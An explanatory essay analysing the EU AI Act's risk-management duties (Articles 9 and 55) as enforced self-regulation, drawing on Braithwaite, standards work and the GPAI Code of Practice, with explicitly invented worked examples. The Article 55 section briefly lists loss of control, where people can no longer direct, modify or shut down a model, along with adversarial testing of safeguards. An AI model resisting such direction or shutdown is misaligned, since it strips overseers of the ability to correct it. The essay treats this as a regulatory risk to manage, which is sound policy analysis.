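# Risk-management duties in the EU AI Act (Articles 9 and 55) as enforced self-regulation

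## Enforced self-regulation and the two duties in the AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which entered into force in August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices outright, sets requirements for AI systems in sensitive uses, and places separate duties on the companies behind general-purpose models, such as the ones that run ChatGPT. Article 9 requires risk management for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 requires it for the most capable general-purpose models. Both duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops the system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider has to find the risks and decide what to do about them, and public authorities can check the work and punish failures.

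The two risk-management duties in the AI Act roughly resemble what regulatory scholars call enforced self-regulation, in which each firm must write its own rules, a public authority approves them, and breaking them is punishable by law. The Act does not use the term, but the comparison is useful because the scholars who developed the model described in some detail what such a system needs and how it tends to go wrong.

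### Braithwaite's proposal

*Enforced Self-Regulation*, by the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1982), starts from a shortage of government inspectors. No government could afford to visit every workplace, read every company's books and test every product, and he did not expect bigger budgets to close the gap. Industry could inspect more businesses. The National Association of Securities Dealers, an American industry body, inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, while the federal securities regulator inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association in 1969. Company inspectors could also be more thorough. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, a team of three from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

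A company that is able to regulate itself may not want to. According to Braithwaite, a voluntary programme stops violations that lose the company money, violations that cost nothing to stop, and a few that are profitable in the short term. For other violations, managers commonly ignore their compliance staff's recommendations.

Detailed state rules had their own failing, which he illustrated with accounting law. A law that spells everything out cannot suit both a backyard business and a multinational bank. But some laws demand only "true and fair" accounts, and a defendant can always find an eminent accountant to approve what it did. His solution was to make each company write specific rules for its own circumstances and then hold it to them. He also expected this to be quicker. If researchers discovered a new industrial carcinogen, every firm would have to write a new rule immediately, and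 the willing firms would be following theirs while the regulator argued with the rest.

With the American legal scholar Ian Ayres he later reworked the article as a chapter of *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which places the model on a middle path between self-regulation and command-and-control rules. The word "enforced" has two senses there: the state compels the firm to regulate itself, and the state can enforce the rules that the firm has written. The model has five elements, each of which one can look for in a statute:

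1. The firm writes its own rules. The law compels it to do so, and the rules must meet minimum standards that the legislature has set.
2. A public authority reviews or ratifies the rules. It approves them or sends them back as too lax, and outside groups can comment before it decides.
3. The firm monitors itself, through an internal compliance group that inspects the business and recommends discipline.
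4. The authority audits that monitoring. Its inspectors check whether the compliance group is independent and tough enough, and make some spot checks of their own.
5. Breach is punishable by law. That goes for a firm that breaks its ratified rules, and also for a compliance director who hides from the authority that management has overruled the group.

Braithwaite found elements of enforced self-regulation already in American law. Coal mine operators submitted roof-support plans to the federal mine safety agency for approval. After one company departed from its approved plan and a roof fall killed a miner, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison. Chrysler paid civil penalties for building cars that did not match the specifications in its approved application, although it argued that their emissions stayed within the federal limit.

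Other cases had only some of the elements of enforced self-regulation. Companies that stored oil had to write spill-prevention plans and faced fines for deviating from them, but the environmental regulator read the plans only after a spill. In drug-testing laboratories, the government wrote the rules and an internal quality unit enforced them. A statute whose drafters did not have enforced self-regulation in mind is therefore also likely to contain only some of the elements.

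### Weaknesses its authors conceded

One objection is that an agency that used to write one rulebook would have to read thousands. Braithwaite replied with figures from the mine safety agency, where most plans took a couple of person-days to approve and unusual ones took up to thirty. About 90 per cent of the dust-control submissions were the agency's own questionnaire, filled in. That is reassuring about the workload, but it also suggests that most firms, if offered a form, will not write their own rules. Coal mines also resemble one another, so a risk plan for a new kind of AI model would probably take closer to thirty person-days to approve.

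Braithwaite worried more about capture. Campaigners who would fight a lax national pollution standard may never hear of a lax permit for one factory, so the regulator and the firm can agree on terms that suit them both. For some hazards, such as the concentration of coal dust in a mine, he thought that only a national, non-negotiable limit would do. Ayres and Braithwaite added a remedy they called tripartism, in which trade unions or other public interest groups comment on the draft rules and, where feasible, sit on the firm's internal inspection group. Firms might also draft loopholes into their own rules. Braithwaite, both alone and with Ayres, concedes that there is no satisfactory answer to this problem, except that long general rules have loopholes as well.

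Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the internal inspector. Managers who cannot overrule a compliance group can still cut its budget, refuse its travel requests or move it to worse offices. Braithwaite answered that he had seen compliance groups in drug companies win such fights, and that the threat of prosecution would make a compliance director more willing to stand up to managers. But the drug industry is a favourable case, because a bad batch brings lawsuits and lost customers, so the firm has its own reasons to catch it. Those reasons are weaker where the harm falls on someone who is not a customer, such as a job applicant whom a screening system wrongly rejects.

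Neither version treats the model as a complete system. Small firms cannot sustain an independent compliance group, so the state must keep inspecting them directly. The evidence is also more limited than some confident passages imply. It consists largely of interviews with executives and officials and partial examples such as the mines, with no comparison of outcomes between industries with and without the model. Braithwaite called the idea "impractical" (the quotation marks are his) and left several legal questions open, including how a legislature should set the penalties.

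### The enforcement pyramid

The 1992 book made enforced self-regulation part of a wider theory, responsive regulation, whose best-known part is the enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to harsher sanctions only when persuasion fails. In the book's example, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and loss of the licence. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there.

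Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic is weak. If it can only punish a television station by taking it off the air, it will almost never dare to, and the station knows this. A graded set of sanctions gives the regulator a credible response to each degree of defiance. If penalties and inspections increase while a firm holds out, the firm also has less reason to delay complying in the hope of negotiating a more lenient deal.

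They went further and claimed that a taller pyramid, one with a more severe sanction at the top, lets regulators do more of their work by talking. They cited a survey of 96 Australian regulators, in which one cluster of agencies had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. They acknowledge that the survey could not measure whether those agencies achieved their goals any better, so the claim is more a plausible conjecture than a finding.

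A companion pyramid applies to whole industries. Self-regulation is at the base, followed by enforced self-regulation, command regulation with discretionary punishment, and, at the top, command regulation with automatic punishment. On this view, enforced self-regulation works partly because an industry that abuses it can expect command regulation instead.

### Neighbouring models

In pure self-regulation, a firm or trade association writes the rules and no public body can punish a breach. Much of AI governance worked this way before the Act. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha and Yeung) describes how technology companies issued ethical codes of conduct as public anxiety rose, and how the Commission at first convened an expert group to write voluntary guidelines.

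Ayres and Braithwaite use "coregulation" to mean that an industry association makes the rules for its industry and the government oversees or ratifies them. Under enforced self-regulation, each firm makes its own rules. The difference matters for the AI Act because industry-wide documents supply much of the Act's detail.

Meta-regulation is harder to distinguish from enforced self-regulation, and scholars use the term in different ways. In the usual sense, the state regulates how firms regulate themselves. It requires a working process for finding and reducing risks and judges that process, but does not turn the firm's own rules into law. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, notes that the label has already been applied to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose risk duties he groups with those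 of Article 55. The two models differ in practice when a company breaks its own risk policy but stays within the statute. Under enforced self-regulation the company has committed an offence, as Chrysler did, whereas under meta-regulation the lapse is at most evidence that its process does not work.

### Who and what the two duties cover

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A system is high-risk if it serves a use that the Act lists or is a safety component of certain regulated products. The listed uses span eight areas, including education and the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Schuett, writing on the draft Act in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), called Article 9 its key provision on risk management. Providers must continue to monitor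 their systems' performance after the sale, keep logs, report serious incidents and feed what they learn back into risk management (CERRE, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, 2025). National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, do most of the supervising. These obligations do not bind providers yet. Legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse et al., 2026).

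Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning those with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A risk is systemic if it has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Palumbo points out that "society as a whole" is vague enough to leave the list open in practice. He also reads the Act as letting providers choose which systemic risks to mitigate and how, under the Commission's supervision. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has exclusive power to supervise and enforce these duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025.

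### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Neither article contains much technical detail. The Act states high-level requirements, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) observes, and leaves the means of meeting them to other documents. The EU has long regulated toys, radio equipment and medical devices this way. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call the Act a hybrid that is mostly product safety and standardisation, with some protection of fundamental rights added.

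The main device is the harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Following one is voluntary, but a provider that does so gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the law presumes it meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees must show why. The provider must still prove that it meets any requirement the standard omits. A provider that uses another method must justify it.

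*Article 55, EU AI Act* (2024) gives providers three ways to demonstrate compliance. Until a harmonised standard is published, they may rely on a code of practice. Complying with a published standard will give them a presumption of conformity, which following the code does not. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

This resembles a variant of the model in which, as Ayres and Braithwaite suggested, the regulator publishes default rules and lets a firm propose its own instead. Small firms then don't have to draft rules, and if the default is strict, any firm that wants to depart from it has to justify doing so. But in their variant the authority must ratify a departure, whereas under the Act most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own conformity. The default under the Act is also not written by a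 public authority. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* warns that large corporations can dominate standard-setting, because the wider consultation that the Act provides for is not binding. Braithwaite feared capture in the private deal between one firm and its regulator, but under the Act it may happen earlier, when a committee drafts the standard for all firms.

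### How scholars describe the Act

Scholars of the Act mostly use terms close to Braithwaite's without applying his model to it. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) comes closest. It describes the approach in the Commission's proposal as hybrid governance, and the provider's monitoring after sale as an element of "regulated self-regulation". Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón also refer to hybrid governance in their study. In their account, summarised in CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, technology companies are subject to the rules and also help define how they work.

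Others are blunter. Wachter (2024) sees an "overreliance on self-regulation" and blames lobbying by large technology companies and member states for weakening the law. Smuha and Yeung argue that many key provisions hand critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective redress. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes up an early observation by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that providers of high-risk systems largely assess themselves, with outside bodies required only for biometric identification. That is true of the uses the Act lists, but products under other EU safety laws follow those laws' assessment procedures, some of which involve an outside body.

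In Braithwaite's terms, these critics accept that the Act has private rule-making and self-monitoring but doubt that it has enough ratification and audit. If they are right, the Act is a partial case at best, closer to the oil-spill example than to the mine-roof example. Reading the Act as enforced self-regulation therefore means testing it against each element of the model, and no settled legal doctrine supports that reading.

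## Article 9: risk management for high-risk systems and the standards behind it

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up a risk management system, run it, document it and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as it stands after the Act's July 2026 amendment. The process continues for as long as the AI system exists, with regular reviews, and the provider must:

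1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate other risks that come to light in the data it collects after the system goes on sale;
4. adopt appropriate and targeted measures against the risks;
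5. judge whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after those measures, is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall.

The measures have an order of priority. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, if they need it, training.

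Providers must test a system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. If they could set the thresholds after testing, they could choose ones that the results already met.

Article 9 requires providers to evaluate risks from misuse and risks that appear after sale, but the step on measures mentions only the risks identified in the first step, which covers intended use. Paragraph 5 refers to all the risks that the provider has identified and evaluated, so the measures probably have to address misuse and post-sale risks too.

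Paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. A provider of recruitment software can lower the software's error rate and warn employers about the remaining errors. It can do little about the risk that most large employers will buy the same product and turn away the same applicants, so it could argue that Article 9 does not cover that risk.

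### Schuett's reading and the final text

Schuett worked from the Commission's 2021 draft and the amendments then under discussion, but much of the structure he described has survived. He saw Article 9 as a backup to the other requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 9 makes providers look for the risks that remain after they have met those requirements.

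He counted a risk as known if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for instance from a public database of AI incidents. For harms that have not happened yet, he proposed that providers must put more effort into foreseeing the more serious ones. He also thought a provider must go through the process at least twice, once during development and once before deployment, because a single round would not run "throughout the entire lifecycle". If the residual risk is still unacceptable after further measures, the provider must stop.

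The draft did not explain what "acceptable" meant. Schuett noted that no harmonised standard existed and that ethicists had not settled how fair a system has to be. He concluded that providers had to decide for themselves what was acceptable, but could not simply apply their own appetite for risk, because the Act exists to protect other people.

The final text still does not define "acceptable", and it is more lenient than the draft in several places. It covers only reasonably foreseeable risks, while the draft covered all foreseeable ones. It requires providers to reduce risks through design only as far as "technically feasible", where the draft said "as far as possible". The Council, which represents the member states, also added paragraph 3. This paragraph may weaken Schuett's stopping rule, since a provider could argue that it need not judge a risk acceptable if it cannot reasonably mitigate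 that risk.

Schuett suggested three amendments to Article 9, and the final text adopts none of them in full. The first was to cover the organisational side of risk management, such as who in the company is responsible for what. Article 17, on quality management, requires providers to set out the responsibilities of management and staff, but it already did so in the draft. (The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code for general-purpose models goes further and names four risk roles.) The second amendment was to require a check on whether the risk management system works, most obviously by internal auditors, and Article 9 has no such requirement. The third was to make clear that the system must reduce individual, collective and societal risks, not just risks to the provider. The final text does not mention society,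 but it names health, safety and fundamental rights, so a system that protects only the company would not comply.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company sells software that screens CVs. Before testing it, the company decides that the rates at which the software wrongly rejects qualified applicants from two groups may differ by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The company then tests the software on 5,000 qualified applicants from each group.

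| Version | Group A wrongly rejected | Group B wrongly rejected | Gap | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 (12%) | 300 (6%) | 6 points | No |
| After retraining | 400 (8%) | 300 (6%) | 2 points | No |
| With human review added | 325 (6.5%) | 275 (5.5%) | 1 point | Yes |

Under Article 9, retraining is a design change, and human review is a control for risks the design has not removed. The company judges the remaining gap acceptable, so the system passes.

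The system passes because the company set the limit at 1.5 points. If the company had chosen 2.5, it could have stopped after retraining, and the system would have wrongly rejected 700 people instead of 600. If it had chosen 0.5, it would still have work to do.

The choice of metric matters too. If the company had instead compared the shares of qualified applicants whom the software lets through, and required group A's share to be at least 0.9 times group B's, the original version would have passed. Group A's share was 88 per cent and group B's was 94 per cent, so group A's was about 0.94 times group B's.

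The final gap is also subject to sampling error. If the people in the test are a random sample of future applicants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points. A company that wanted to be 95 per cent sure of meeting its limit would therefore have judged that its system failed the test.

Article 9 requires metrics and thresholds appropriate to the system's intended purpose, which does not clearly rule out any of these choices. But whatever threshold the company chose, if more retraining could feasibly have narrowed the gap, the company should have done it before relying on human review.

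### What counts as acceptable

The draft's phrase "as far as possible" came from EU law on medical devices, where it had caused trouble. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) report that the Commission objected in 2010 to a standard that let manufacturers take costs into account. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers could not consider costs in Europe. The industry group for certification bodies said it was unclear when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

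Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, borrowed partly from negligence law, that weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution and any loss of usefulness. They wanted the risk of harm to count for more. One option they favoured was the safety engineers' principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which excuses a company only from precautions whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the final text in much the same way.

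A pure cost-benefit test, which comes from the economic analysis of accident law, would require less. The provider adds precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose that human review in the CV example costs €60,000 and prevents 100 wrongful rejections, or €600 each. If a wrongful rejection causes €400 of harm, the provider can skip the review. Under the reasonableness test, it would probably have to carry out the review, because €600 is not grossly disproportionate to €400.

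The argument for cost-benefit analysis is that the Act also aims to support innovation, and a stricter test might make useful systems too expensive to sell. But it would require putting a price on a wrongful rejection, and there is no accepted way to price discrimination. The final text also leaves out Parliament's proposal to weigh risk measures against a system's benefits, whereas medical device law expressly refers to a benefit-risk ratio.

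A reasonableness test fits the final wording of Article 9 better, although the legislative history does not clearly favour it either, since the legislators dropped Parliament's phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Article 9 ties design changes to technical feasibility and does not mention cost, but "reasonably" in paragraph 3 and "appropriate balance" in paragraph 4 leave some room for proportionality. No court has had to choose between the readings, because the duty does not apply yet.

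Under both tests, the company makes the first judgement and saves money by finding a risk acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore wanted regulators and affected groups to have a say. Parliament's version would have involved experts and external stakeholders "when relevant", but the final text omits this too.

When an authority reviews the decision after someone has been harmed, hindsight makes the harm look more predictable than it was. One remedy would be to borrow the business judgement rule from company law and ask whether the provider decided carefully based on what it knew at the time. This would protect conscientious providers but make it harder for an authority to challenge a lax threshold set through an orderly process.

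### The draft standard on risk management

Providers might expect harmonised standards to supply the missing detail. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national bodies, to write the standards. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the two organisations had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

JTC 21's draft on risk management is prEN 18228. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), describes a process with a written plan, a file of records, a hierarchy of controls and an evaluation of overall residual risk. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

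The CV company would therefore need a policy and a process for setting its limit, but it would still choose the number itself. One annex discusses criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and another discusses the evidence behind them. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance and add no requirements.

A practical reason for leaving the levels open is that the same standard has to cover recruitment software, exam marking and credit scoring, and no single error rate would suit them all. Separate limits for particular uses would be possible in principle, much like the national limit Braithwaite wanted for coal dust.

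The draft does not yet provide a presumption of conformity. Its German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026 and was still a draft when that period closed.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further ahead. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July as the first standard to support the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became a harmonised standard with legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

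EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, so a provider that follows it still has to show separately that its risk management meets Article 9. The draft released for comment, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, has clauses on roles and review, and an informative annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. That is closer to what Schuett proposed than anything in Article 9.

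### Faster standards and later deadlines

In October 2025 the two organisations adopted an exceptional procedure to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee's working groups would give final comments on each draft before public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the organisations would skip the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with faults that commenters had already pointed out.

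The legislators also postponed the deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026. It cites the late standards and delays in setting up national supervision and conformity assessment as reasons for the change. The uses listed in the Act have 16 more months, until December 2027, and safety components of regulated products have 12 more, until August 2028.

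The law firm Cooley notes that if a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A CV screener that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without an Article 9 process.

When standards are missing, Article 41 also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules. A provider that follows them gains the same presumption of conformity that standards give. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought such rules could set out principles for acceptable risk with more legitimacy than a private standard. Postponement, by contrast, gives the standards bodies more time and leaves them in charge of the detail.

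### The objection to private standard-setting

Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that standards bodies have the legitimacy or expertise to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. The committees typically consist of technology industry insiders and have little experience of human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money and standing to take part. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also criticised the process and called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

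CEN-CENELEC replies that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation of any European work on AI standards, including small firms, academics and NGOs, and that stakeholders can comment during the public enquiry. The consumer organisation ANEC has contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). In response to a complaint before the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that it reviews each harmonised standard before publishing the reference that gives it legal effect.

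These replies show that outsiders can take part, but not how often their input changes the text. The draft standard on risk management leaves each provider to decide how much risk the public must accept. This is a somewhat different problem from the one critics feared, which was that a private committee would decide. The Commission can review the process in the standard, but not the risk levels, because the standard sets none.

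### Self-assessment before sale

Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its technical documentation, which covers risk management, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then draws up an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which is also used on toys and electrical goods.

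The provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body.

The CV company would therefore assess its 1.5-point limit itself. Nobody outside the company has to read the documents before the software starts rejecting applicants, though a national authority can ask for them later and impose fines.

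### How Article 9 compares with Braithwaite's model

Article 9 includes the first element of enforced self-regulation, since the law requires each provider to write criteria and thresholds for its own system. But Braithwaite also expected the legislature to set minimum standards, and the requirement that residual risk be "acceptable" barely amounts to one. The duty to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible is firmer, although a provider will usually know better than an authority what is feasible.

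Public ratification is mostly missing. The Commission reviews standards for the whole industry and notified bodies examine some systems, but no authority approves a typical provider's criteria, and outside groups get no chance to comment on them. The CV company is much like the oil companies in Braithwaite's article, whose plans the regulator read only after a spill.

The Act partly provides for self-monitoring. Providers must test their systems, review their risk management and collect data after sale, and Article 17 requires them to allocate responsibilities. Braithwaite wanted an internal compliance group independent enough to stand up to management. Article 9 does not require one, so the manager who wants to launch a product can also decide that its residual risk is acceptable.

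## Article 55: systemic-risk duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 is much shorter than Article 9. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page gives the text (the institute is a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI). The provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour;
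2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 9 at least requires residual risk to be "acceptable", but Article 55 sets no level to which a provider must reduce a risk. The Code of Practice supplies an acceptability test and most of the procedure.

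### What makes a risk systemic

To count as systemic under the Act, a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for example through products that other companies build on the model.

The condition about capabilities excludes many risks. If a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men, and much weaker chatbots do the same, the provider can argue that this bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities and so is not a systemic risk, however many people use the chatbot.

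Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in and sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters and the same training data would need 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

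A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission, the provider can argue in that notification that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

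The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) put the number of models above the threshold at about 33. One provider can have several such models, so this figure alone does not show that the chairs' assumption was wrong.

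The Code makes the definition more concrete. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
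- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected to the first draft's list of risks (CDT, 2024). It saw no clear evidence that current or imminent models added significantly to the weapons and cyber risks, and it considered "loss of control" broad and vague. The final chapter describes each risk in more detail, which partly addresses the vagueness. The evidence has changed too. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), cites dangerous cyberattack capabilities and loss-of-control incidents in 2026.

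CDT also feared that these risks would draw resources away from more concrete ones, and that concern is still valid. The chapter mentions discrimination and privacy only as examples for a provider to consider when it compiles its own list of further risks, and the condition about capabilities lets the provider exclude many of those risks.

### Three routes to compliance

Until a harmonised standard covers these duties, a provider must either rely on the Code or demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Article 55 reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, although CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories to the Code gain it. The Code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" (Future of Life Institute copy).

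The advantage of signing is mostly practical. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers.

### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The AI Office organised the Code's drafting, and 13 independent experts led it. Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office, reports that over 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented during the eleven months of drafting. She argues that her employer's process could be more legitimate than ordinary standard-setting, where participation fees can exclude smaller groups, but concedes that some of the inclusion may have been for show.

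Oleart and Flores Moleón are more critical. In CircleID's summary, they call large technology companies "co-stewards" of the rules because the companies help put risk assessment into practice and supply much of the expertise and infrastructure. Signatories also discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. The AI Office still assesses compliance and enforces the Act, according to the same summary.

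*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to require updated reports only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. It also objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models. The final chapter still requires six-monthly updates for a provider's most capable models and adequate access for outside evaluators, with exceptions to both, so the lobbying had limited success at most.

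Companies probably influenced the Code more through documents they had already published. The chapter's central requirement is a written safety framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic each had one before the Code existed. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The Code adds requirements that most of these documents did not meet. CSET noted that assessments of the companies had found acceptable-risk thresholds "almost universally undefined".

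The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the rest of the Code "overreach", TechInformed reported. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese company was among the first signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are still not on the list. All these companies must comply with Article 55 if they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

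### One model's path through the Code

The company and figures in this example are invented. A signatory is training the 400-billion-parameter model described above and has notified the Commission.

The company first writes a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, who is responsible, and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

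The company then identifies the model's risks. It must include the four mandatory ones and look for others, and it develops scenarios of how each could cause harm. For each mandatory risk it has to define tiers in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For cyber offence, the company uses a test of 200 simulated attacks:

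| Tier | Attacks the model completes | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% | Monitoring of use |
| 2 | Over 20%, up to 50% | Filters and training to refuse harmful requests |
| 3 | Over 50%, up to 80% | Access for vetted customers only |
| 4 | Over 80% | No release |

The evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. The AI Office has held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the workshop report.

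The model completes 88 of the 200 attacks, or 44 per cent, which is within tier 2. But the Code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that the testers missed some of the model's abilities. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the company has to treat the score as 54 per cent and put the model in tier 3, whereas with a margin of 5 points the model would stay in tier 2 and the company could sell it to anyone.

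The company chooses its own margin, which must be "appropriate". The AI Office would have a good argument that 5 points is too low, because the sampling error of a 200-task test at this score is about 7 points either way. It would have a harder time showing that 10 points is too low.

The company chooses 10 points, restricts access to vetted customers and tests whether attackers can get around its safeguards. It then repeats the whole assessment. Under the Code, it can proceed only if it judges each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

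It must also protect the model against theft, at least by insiders and by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This duty does not apply if a more capable model is already free to download, presumably because a thief would have little to gain.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report. The report has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the conditions under which they would no longer be. It also includes the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside evaluators.

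The main deadlines are:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the framework or an update | Five business days after confirming it |
| Reassess the framework | At least every 12 months after release |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith |
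| Update the model report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
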